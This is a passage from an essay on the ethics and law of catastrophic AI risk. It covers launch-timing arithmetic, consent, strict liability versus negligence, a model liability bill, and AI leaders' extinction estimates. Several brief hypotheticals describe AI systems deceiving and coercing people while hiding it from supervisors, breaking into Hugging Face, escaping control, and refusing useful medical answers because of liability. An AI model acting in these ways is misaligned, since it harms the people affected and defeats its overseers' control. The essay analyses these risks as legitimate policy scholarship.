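Waiting could make superintelligence safer, but people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's equation for the best launch date implies launching when the risk has fallen to

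(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. He sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 2.5 percent. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 percent. Another year of research would then save about as many people from a failed launch as would die while waiting. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait is about nine years. Starting from 20 percent, it is about eight months.

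The assumed death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8 percent of the population a year, because most people are not yet old. Using that rate in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once developers have a finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to move quickly until AGI is ready and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It considers only people now alive, and he cautions that choosing the best date overall would require considering other factors.

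### The patient who did not choose

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but building superintelligence would be like performing a single operation on eight billion people, including many who feel healthy and some who have said no. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom writes "not a word about consent". He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

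People who accept Bostrom's reasoning could still disagree about whether to launch superintelligence. Suppose it would add 20 years to each life. Someone with 10 years left would gain from launching at any risk of death below 67 percent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the older person should favor a launch and the younger one should oppose it. Patients considering surgery can each decide for themselves, but a launch would affect both people, so one person's choice would be imposed on the other.

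The people who choose the launch date may also be unusually willing to gamble. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but the model implied that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

Bostrom's supporters can answer that waiting lacks consent too, since nobody asked the people who will die this year whether they wanted a slower and safer program. Aaronson makes a related point about campaigners against nuclear power, who he thinks increased dependence on fossil fuels while believing they were saving the world. But a surgeon who operates on a patient against his will and kills him commits a serious wrong, whereas one who declines to operate leaves him with his disease. People who give weight to this difference can accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still reject the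 launch, because his models count a death from a failed launch and a death from old age in the same way, apart from the years lost.

### Where welfare and fairness agree

Welfare and fairness often lead to the same recommendation. In the table, fairness means Hansson's requirement that each exposed person get a fair share. Häggström would also require consent.

| Situation | Expected welfare | Fairness |
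|---|---|---|
| High risk and small benefits | Stop | Stop |
| Low risk and large benefits for everyone | Go ahead | Go ahead if the shares are fair |
| Low risk and large benefits that miss many of the people exposed | Go ahead if the total gain is large enough | Stop or share the benefits |
| A short delay would make the system much safer | Wait | Wait |

On both views, it is also wrong for a company to take a new 2 percent risk with every minor product, because the risks add up while each release brings only part of the benefit.

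Concern for fairness can favor an earlier launch. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many theories of justice give these people's interests extra weight, which would bring the launch forward. An earlier launch helps them only if the new treatments reach them, and Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that the leading country and the developers would take a disproportionate share of the gains.

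## The case that a one-sided risk becomes fair if its makers pay for harm

Governments could let developers keep their gains from AGI but make them pay for its accidents. Supporters of this approach can accept that the farmer in Bolivia bears a one-sided risk. They think developers may still impose it on him if they pay for any harm they cause, including harm they took care to avoid. Fletcher's theory leads to much the same rule for useful activities, but Keating explains more fully why payment would make the risk fair.

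### The sailor and the drydock

One night in March 1963, a sailor named Lane returned drunk to his US Coast Guard ship, which was under repair in a floating drydock in Brooklyn. On his way aboard, probably without knowing why, he turned three large wheels and flooded the tanks on one side of the dock. The ship slid off its blocks and partly sank. The dock's owner sued the government, which argued that Lane had not been acting for his employer.

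Judge Friendly made the government pay. His reason was that an enterprise "cannot justly disclaim responsibility" for accidents characteristic of its activities, and sailors often come back from leave drunk. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would have owed nothing, because any customer might do that. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, points out that Friendly did not expect liability to prevent accidents, since the dock's owner could easily have put locks on the wheels. Friendly also did not think the government should pay just because it could afford to.

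Keating develops this into a general theory, in which strict liability applies to people who take a reasonable risk but unreasonably refuse to pay for the injuries that result. A company can therefore be justified in running a factory and still owe compensation to a neighbor it injures. If it has to pay, it can raise its prices to cover part of the cost, so that its owners and customers, who benefit from the factory, share the loss.

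Fletcher saw no point in strict liability among people who endanger each other equally. Keating agrees about rare accidents between individuals, like Kendall's blow with the stick. But a company that fills enough bottles can be sure that some will burst, and it can spread the cost over everyone who buys them. Keating thinks such a company should pay for the harm even if the risks are reciprocal. His argument therefore applies to AI companies even if the risks of AI turn out to be reciprocal, like those of driving.

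The attack on Hugging Face seems to meet Friendly's test. A break-in is a characteristic accident of testing how well AI models can hack, even if nobody foresaw the particular software flaw. On Keating's view, OpenAI should pay for the damage whether or not it was careless.

This theory fits human extinction badly, because extinction could happen only once and would leave no customers to share the cost. Weil's proposal is meant to make developers pay for that risk while people are still alive to receive the money.

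### Charging for the accident that might have happened

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with carbon dioxide. A government can tax carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from each ton, even though nobody can trace a given flood to a given factory. The danger an AI company adds is hard to estimate beforehand, but an accident is easier to trace to the system that caused it. Weil therefore prefers lawsuits to a tax.

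Gabriel Weil would treat training and deploying frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, so that developers would be strictly liable. Ordinary damages would then cover accidents that a company can afford to pay for. But Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that some harms are "practically non-compensable". These include extinction, disasters that stop the courts from working, and damage so great that it bankrupts the company.

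Weil proposes adding punitive damages, which are payments on top of the victim's actual loss, when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. In his example, an AI system has trouble recruiting people for a drug trial, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

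The jury would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil admits that this is hard, but points out that regulators also have to estimate risks, and must do so before any system has failed. A jury could at least learn from how the system failed. Its estimate would not have to be exact, because developers will take about the right amount of care if juries are right on average.

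Weil would also have legislatures require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. Insurers would charge developers for the risk from the day they deployed a system. A developer that could neither buy enough insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy.

### The price of a one-in-a-million risk

Suppose a developer's conduct has a chance *q* of causing an uncompensable loss *L*, and a chance *p* of causing an accident that people survive. The expected uncompensable loss is *qL*. A court can collect only after a survivable accident, so the developer's expected payment will match this loss if the extra award is

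*qL* / *p*.

Let *q* be one in a million and *p* be 10 percent. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, according to Filan, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss is an expected loss of $80 billion, and dividing by 10 percent gives an extra award of $800 billion.

The formula also shows that Weil's award in the drug trial is too small unless the smaller accident was certain to happen. If that accident had a 10 percent chance, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for creating an expected loss of $2 billion. The full award would have to be $20 billion.

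Few companies, if any, could pay $800 billion. Weil says insurance policies now cover at most about $10 billion. With *p* at 10 percent, that would cover the extra award only for an extinction risk of 1 in 80 million or less. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the award for a risk of up to 1 in 800,000. Above that risk, it would have no more to lose by making its system more dangerous. If the company took the 1 percent risk that Häggström's taxi driver proposed, it would expect to pay at most $100 billion for an expected loss of $800 trillion.

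The limit on what a company can pay also creates a bad incentive. Suppose a developer worth $800 billion finds a way to make small accidents ten times rarer without reducing the risk of extinction. The award should rise to $8 trillion, but the developer still cannot lose more than $800 billion, so its expected payment falls from $80 billion to $8 billion. It would save an expected $72 billion by preventing accidents that could have served as warnings, while the risk of extinction stayed the same. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if survivable accidents are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent them do little to prevent catastrophes, but he sees no strong reason to expect either.

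American law is another obstacle, because it generally allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them far exceed the actual loss. In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness.

Compulsory insurance deals with insolvency more directly, but it could amount to a ban. If a legislature required $800 billion of coverage and nobody would sell it, most developers would have to stop, a consequence Weil accepts. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favors strict liability for AI but would cap it, as is done for nuclear power. Weil rejects a cap because he wants developers to bear the largest risks.

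### A model bill for catastrophic harm

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill classifies developing, training and releasing frontier models as abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophes.

The bill covers a developer that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in a training run, a threshold each state could change, and that controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, and the developers can then divide the cost among themselves. The bill exempts passive investors, independent businesses that use or resell the model, companies that only supply computing power, ordinary users and universities.

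Harm counts as catastrophic if it meets any of these tests:

- at least 100 people die
- at least 500 people suffer serious injury or illness
- critical infrastructure suffers significant disruption
- property damage exceeds $1 billion within a year

The deaths or injuries can come from one event or build up over a year across a single developer's models.

The developer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful, or that the model acted on its own, unexpectedly, or against its design. It cannot use a contract to make its customers pay instead. It can still argue that its model did not cause the harm or that its contribution was too remote. If it published a model for anyone to download and modify, it remains liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes.

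The bill's findings give two reasons that resemble Keating's and Fletcher's: a few companies profit from the activity, and reasonable care cannot remove the danger. But neither reason explains why strict liability should begin at 100 deaths. A family that loses someone in an accident that kills 50 people has the same complaint as a family that loses someone in a larger one, yet it would have to rely on other law, which may require proof of negligence. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not qualify, because nobody died and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

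The bill adds strict liability for the disasters that developers are least able to pay for, but it leaves out the punitive damages and compulsory insurance that Weil proposes. After a disaster costing $200 billion, victims could collect no more than the liable companies had.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan mostly sets aside fairness between injurer and victim. He thinks preventing an enormous disaster may matter more, and that ordinary moral thinking is divided about when careful people should pay. He adds that a rule can wrong outsiders if it deprives them of something they need, such as software that protects them from hackers.

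Ramakrishnan's main argument concerns benefits that developers cannot charge for. Imagine that a chatbot's answer about the safe dose of a medicine is worth $10 to users and their families, earns the developer $1 and causes an expected $3 of harm through misuse. The answer does more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 each time, so it would program the chatbot to refuse. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay only if it was unreasonable to provide the answer. He expects the same problem with medical diagnosis, programming lessons and tools for finding flaws in software, and notes that liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

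Weil had already answered a similar argument in 2024, in a reply to an earlier article by Ramakrishnan and two colleagues. He would subsidize useful kinds of AI directly instead of letting developers leave their victims uncompensated. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. A general grant would make the developer richer, but the developer would still lose $2 on each answer about medicine. Only a subsidy specifically for medical answers would help, and he thinks governments would struggle to design thousands of such subsidies.

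Ramakrishnan's practical objection is a good one, but it does not explain why the victim should bear the harm for everyone else's benefit. Fletcher raised the same question about the streetcar passengers. Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest for people who chose to use a chatbot and usually gain from it. It is much weaker for the farmer in Bolivia or a company attacked by an escaped AI agent, because having to compensate them would not give a developer the same reason to make its chatbot refuse medical questions.

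Ramakrishnan would make it easier for such victims to win. If a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a human, a jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove it had been careful. Hugging Face could use this rule, since a person who broke into its systems would have committed a crime. Unlike under strict liability, a developer could still avoid paying by convincing the jury that it took reasonable care.

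### Could a court call the whole project careless?

In a July 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider how carefully someone did a dangerous thing and largely ignore the decision to do it at all. If scientists don't know how to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behavior, a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

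Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathize with a developer who released a dangerous model and then said that nothing could have made it safer. He found no case in which an AI developer had tried this defense.

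This answers Weil when the release was unreasonable. But suppose a model has a small chance of killing 1,000 people and a much larger chance of curing a common cancer. If it killed them, a court might decide that releasing it was reasonable, and the victims' families would then receive nothing under negligence law. Under Keating's theory, which was meant for such cases, the developer did nothing wrong by taking the risk but would do wrong by refusing to pay the families.

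### When the damage exceeds the company's wealth

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harm it could not pay for. He imagines a developer with $5 billion choosing among three safety programs to guard against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The developer's total below is the cost of the program plus the probability of disaster times its $5 billion, while society's total uses the full $200 billion.

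| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer does best with the basic program, although the comprehensive one is best for society. A negligence rule can help, because a developer that meets the court's standard owes no damages. If the court requires the advanced program, that program becomes the developer's cheapest choice, at a total of $50 million.

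However, a court that weighed all the costs and benefits would require the comprehensive program. The developer would then have to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to keep the basic program and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan's example therefore supports negligence only when adequate care costs less than the developer expects to lose without it.

Weil's compulsory insurance would solve this problem if insurers could cover the full $200 billion. A fair premium would make the developer's total cost equal to society's, so the developer would choose the comprehensive program. With policies limited to about $10 billion, the developer would have to pay the rest itself.

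A very large award could also make a company more reckless. A developer that already expects to go bankrupt has little more to lose, so it might rush out a powerful new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks any kind of liability can have this effect, though it is probably weaker under negligence. An award of $800 billion for an accident that people survived could put a developer in this position.

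### Reasons not to look for danger

Liability can also discourage developers from studying their own systems. If a company records a danger, a victim's lawyer can later use the record to show that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because outsiders depend on developers to discover what frontier models can do.

He concedes that neither negligence nor strict liability avoids the problem. Under negligence, evidence that a developer knew about a danger helps to prove that it was careless. Under strict liability, the developer has more to fear from evidence that its model caused the harm. It might publish a model for anyone to download, because victims would then find it harder to prove which model a criminal had used. Under negligence, a court could find the developer careless for taking that risk.

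Weil argues the opposite, because negligence requires companies only to follow established safety practices, whereas strict liability makes them pay for every accident and so gives them a reason to invent better practices. This advantage matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. But a company can want safer models and still avoid keeping records that would help its victims in court.

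Near-miss damages worsen this conflict because the award depends on the estimated chance of catastrophe. In the earlier example, an internal memo estimating the chance of extinction at one in a million would support an award of $800 billion, while an estimate of one in ten million would support only $80 billion. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer that staff not put any estimate in writing.

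Ramakrishnan suggests extra penalties for companies that fail to investigate harm or to hire independent auditors. He doubts they would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to look for dangers, under independent supervision, before anyone gets hurt. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation where liability falls short.

### Nobody left to pay or be paid

Even if Weil's damages made developers careful, they would not compensate most of the people at risk. An award of $800 billion would come to $100 for every person alive, but the victims of the smaller accident would receive all of it. The farmer in Bolivia, who faced the same chance of extinction, would get nothing. This matters little for Weil's aim, which is to change what developers do, but it is a serious problem if payment is supposed to make the risk fair to the farmer.

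A developer could instead pay everyone beforehand. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million chance of death would cost $10 per person, and a 1 percent chance would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in all. The farmer might find $10 a good price for such a small risk, but he could not refuse the deal if he didn't.

After human extinction there would be no company to sue and no court to hear the case. When someone dies in an ordinary accident, their family can claim compensation, but in an extinction the family would be dead too.

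## What AI leaders knew and said about the chance of catastrophe

Fletcher would not make a developer pay for harm from a one-sided risk if the developer had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. The man who honked at a tug on Lake Erie had no fair chance of knowing that his horn would be taken as a signal, and the taxi driver in *Cordas* had a gun pointed at him. An AI company that pleaded either excuse would have to show that its position was similar. The best evidence of what it knew and whether it had a choice would be what its leaders said before anything went wrong.

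### The public record

Häggström recalls that in interviews in 2023, Sam Altman repeatedly described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us". In May of that year, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis and hundreds of others signed a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

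People in the industry call their personal estimate of the danger "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked Amodei for his in September 2025, he said he hated the term but gave a number. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) collected similar remarks by Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai. Pichai added that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. This is reassuring only if people can see the danger growing in time to act.

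Most of the public learned of these estimates in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* also quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or making it act as people intend. He rated the risk from existing models as low, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was speaking for himself, not the company.

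Two weeks later, on September 23, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei said AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Altman warned the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too important to slow down.

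Scientists outside the companies disagree more widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99.99 percent. Two more estimates followed in October 2026, from Nate Soares of MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, and from a former Google DeepMind researcher in RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade*.

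| Speaker | Occasion | Event and stated chance | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Interviews, 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" as the worst case, no number | Not stated | Häggström |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | *The Logan Bartlett Show*, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, 10 to 25% | Not stated | Häggström |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported June 2025 | AI destroys the world, up to 20% | Not stated | Axios |
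| Sundar Pichai, Google | Lex Fridman's podcast, 2025 | Underlying risk "actually pretty high", no number | Not stated | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Axios summit, September 17, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly", 25% | Not stated | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Post on X, September 2026 | AI kills all humans, over 10% | 10 years | Outlook India |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | UN Security Council, September 23, 2026 | "We could lose control of the future to AI", no number | Not stated | Mint |
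| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Reported September 2026 | Human extinction, 10 to 20% | Not stated | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | Reported September 2026 | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", no number | Not stated | Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI | UN Security Council, September 23, 2026 | "The dangers are real and imminent", no number | Not stated | The Korea Times |
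| Nate Soares, MIRI | Interview, October 2026 | Humanity is gone, over 50% | 10 years | Business Today |
| Former Google DeepMind researcher | NDTV World Summit, October 23, 2026 | AI kills humanity, one in three | 10 years | RadarOnline |

### What the numbers mean

These percentages are personal judgments, because there are no past cases to count. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers one is "just making a wild guess". Axios points out that someone inside an AI company who gives a figure of 10 percent may just be very unsure.

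Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a percentage makes a guess about extinction sound scientific. That is true, but leaving out the number would not improve the guess. If a speaker says only that extinction is "possible", listeners cannot tell whether he means one chance in a million or one in three.

The speakers were also guessing about different events. Hubinger meant the death of every human, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could include a collapse that many people survive. Amodei gave the other 75 percent to things going "really, really well", which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably dividing the possibilities roughly rather than forecasting extinction.

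The annual risk also depends on the period an estimate covers. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 percent chance over a decade is about 1 percent a year. Amodei's 25 percent would be about 2.8 percent a year over a decade but only 0.3 percent a year over a century, and he did not say which period he had in mind. Such details are easily lost. Shendruk changed Hubinger's decade to "by 2030", and *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, an article in the Canadian newspaper L'Express, credited Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

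Amodei has since moved away from giving a single number. In a CNN interview described in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he said that "10 percent" makes the future sound like a roll of the dice, when the danger depends on which path the industry takes. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent with developers cooperating and 40 percent with them racing, and both courses were equally likely, the overall chance would be 20.5 percent. That average doesn't show that developers help decide which risk everyone faces.

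When Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026, he said he expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers built it without better alignment methods.

Surveys show that other AI researchers share the leaders' worries. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, cite surveys of thousands of AI researchers that put the chance of humans losing control of AI, with extinction or a similarly bad result, at 19 percent. Salib and Goldstein do not say whether this is an average or a median, and the two can differ widely. If nine researchers answer 5 percent and one answers 95 percent, the average is 14 percent but the median is 5 percent. The figure also remains a guess however many researchers are surveyed, because they all lack the same evidence.

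### The charge of marketing

Warning that a product could end the world also advertises the product's power. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that some people saw it as a calculated use of fear. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN, suggested to the BBC that some of the warnings might reflect companies' need for publicity as they prepare to go public, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*.

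Marketing does not explain all of the statements. A senior employee who admits that the company has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to reassure investors. Coxon gave his warning as he left his job in the industry. Soares says he has put nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, which suggests that he is sincere. Companies can also have commercial reasons to downplay the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks of AI.

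If AI leaders exaggerated the chance of catastrophe to impress investors, their numbers are poor evidence of how large the danger is. But the exaggeration would not support a company's claim that it didn't know about the danger. Amodei knew about it if he believed his 25 percent estimate, and even if he exaggerated, he had heard the warnings and could have looked into them.

### Does a stated 25 percent rule out ignorance?

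Häggström calls the idea that the leaders were unaware of the risk "untenable". They are certainly unlike the man on Lake Erie.

AI leaders knew a catastrophe was possible but had no way of knowing how likely it was. They could say this in their defense, but people who impose ordinary hazards are often in the same position. A blaster does not know which rock will hit which house, yet Fletcher thought blasters seldom have an excuse.

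Uncertainty about the size of a danger could excuse a developer only if it had no choice but to act despite that uncertainty. In Steigleder's example, Smith did not know whether the pistol was loaded, but he could have left it on the table. Similarly, a company that does not know whether its next model will be safe can do more research before building it. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks the company is not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, so its own staff can name a large part of what it still has to learn.

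A leader who stays silent about the chance of catastrophe has no better claim to Fletcher's excuse of ignorance than one who gives a public estimate. The excuse depends on what a person had a fair chance to find out, and the head of any frontier company could have read the 2023 statement. A public estimate makes a leader's knowledge easier to prove.

It is harder to judge someone who has considered the warnings and sincerely rejects them. If LeCun's company caused a catastrophe, he could say that he had examined the arguments and found them weak. Whether his mistake excused him would depend on how good his reasons were and whether he had tested them as carefully as the stakes required.

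### If the real danger is tiny

Suppose LeCun is right that the chance of extinction is one in a billion, while Amodei sincerely believes it is 25 percent. Under Fletcher's test, a court considers the danger before it considers excuses. If the court measured the danger correctly, it would find almost no risk to compare, because Amodei's belief would not itself endanger the farmer in Bolivia, and Amodei would need no excuse.

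Steigleder would say that if a reasonable person with Amodei's information would take a large danger seriously, then imposing it on people without sufficient reason wrongs them, even if it later turns out that nothing could have gone wrong.

On this view, an act does not wrong others just because the person doing it sincerely believes it endangers them. A man who believes that stepping on a crack in the pavement will kill his neighbors does not wrong them by walking down the street, since no reasonable person would share his belief. Fear of AI differs from that superstition because Hinton, Bengio and many of the researchers in the surveys take the danger seriously, and others can examine their reasons. Their agreement makes it hard for a developer to dismiss the worry without a good argument, though it does not prove that the danger is large.

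A sincere belief also affects how much blame someone deserves. If the man who fears the cracks steps on one anyway, he shows that he is willing to kill his neighbors, even though they are in no danger. After releasing a model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Anyone who continued for that reason would be acting out of curiosity, not ignorance or compulsion.

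### "Someone else will build it"

Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they have to build the technology themselves. Other developers could make the same argument about Anthropic.

AI leaders have had years to think, while the driver in *Cordas* had only a few seconds to act. The catastrophe they fear would come from future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Coxon was able to stop by resigning. An executive who stops may lose money and influence but, unlike the driver, does not face a gunman.

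The taxi driver jumped out to escape the robber, but a developer does not escape a rival's AI by building another dangerous one. This difference remains even if the rival's AI might kill the developer too, which he could argue is as serious a threat as a gun.

The companies also helped to create the race, whereas the driver did nothing to bring the robber into his cab. Häggström traces the race through the companies' founding. DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders shared that ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later gave rise to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company could more plausibly say than the last that it had joined a race already under way, but each also gave the others another competitor. Fletcher would not let a person plead an emergency that he created himself. If two men race their cars through a town and kill a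 pedestrian, neither is excused because the other would not have slowed down.

Bengio told the Security Council that the race is "the product of choices" and that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable". But on CNN he stressed that people can choose the right path. He also promised the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make its releases safe, which it can do only if it is not compelled to race.

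The companies still face pressure to continue. The day before the briefing, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. A company that stops cannot count on its government to stop its rivals, so it might give up its business without making anyone much safer. This strengthens the case for rules that bind every developer, but it does not force any company to continue.

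Amodei has a better argument, but it is a justification rather than an excuse. He told CNN that if responsible developers go too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology" and the danger will rise. By this argument, Anthropic's work is right because it makes a catastrophe less likely. Steigleder would accept such a reason if the work were the only way to avoid a greater risk.

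Testing the argument requires comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without Anthropic. Suppose the other developers alone would create a 20 percent chance. Anthropic's participation would protect people if its safety research lowered this to 15 percent, but endanger them if competition from Anthropic made everyone hurry and raised it to 25 percent. A single estimate such as Amodei's 25 percent cannot show which is true, because it covers only the case in which Anthropic participates.

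### The physicists at Trinity

The fear that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere went back to 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might keep spreading.

In 1946, a year after the Trinity test in New Mexico, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a report. They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses would always be larger, so the reaction would die out. But they called for further work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", which shows that some doubt remained even after the test.

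Häggström sees similar caution in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own. It released the model even though it said that fully understanding these risks would take further research.

A numerical estimate of the risk from Trinity also appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. In her account, Compton would have abandoned the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected this figure and insisted that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable. Compton's number is therefore better evidence of the risk he would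 have tolerated than of any risk the physicists had calculated.

Hubinger's 10 percent is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. The physicists could apply known laws to a particular explosion, while Hubinger was making a personal judgment about machines that do not yet exist. But this difference does not excuse AI developers who plead ignorance. If an unknown reaction had ignited the atmosphere, the physicists could have said that they had investigated the danger and their calculations had ruled it out, but a developer who goes ahead while expecting a 10 percent chance of extinction cannot say the same.

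By the time of the test, the physicists had a weaker case that they were compelled to build the bomb. Many had joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany surrendered in May 1945. The test went ahead in July, while the war with Japan continued.

Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later said that people discover deep things in science because it is possible to discover them. Altman echoed him in 2019, saying that "technology happens because it is possible". A developer with that motive would keep developing AGI even if every rival stopped.

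## Whether promised benefits reach the people who bear the risk

A developer with no excuse for endangering people can still argue that those people will be better off. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which includes the farmer in Bolivia. Hansson would accept the risk to the farmer if the farmer gained from it and got a fair share of the advantages. The argument therefore depends on what AI companies have promised people like the farmer, and on whether the companies have to deliver it.

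### Using AI, sharing profits and paying for harm

The farmer could gain from AGI by using it. He might ask a free chatbot about a crop disease or take a drug that AI helped discover. A company might also pay him a share of its profits. If an AI system ruined his harvest, its developer might compensate him for the loss.

A useful product, a share of the profits, and compensation serve different purposes. A company that offers a useful product can raise the price or withdraw it. The farmer would receive a share of the profits even if AI never harmed him, but he would receive compensation only after a loss, and it would at best restore what he had lost. If he lost $1,000 worth of quinoa and received $1,000, he would have gained nothing, so the payment could not also count as his share of the advantages. Commissioner Earl blurred this distinction when he held that Losee's share in the general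 good had already compensated him for the boiler explosion.

Some pledges fall between benefits and compensation. In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, set aside $250 million to help workers and economies that AI disrupts, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI's $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). Retraining makes up for part of what a worker loses when she loses her job, so it is closer to compensation than to a benefit. But she has no right to the money, unlike someone who wins a lawsuit.

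### OpenAI's promise to humanity

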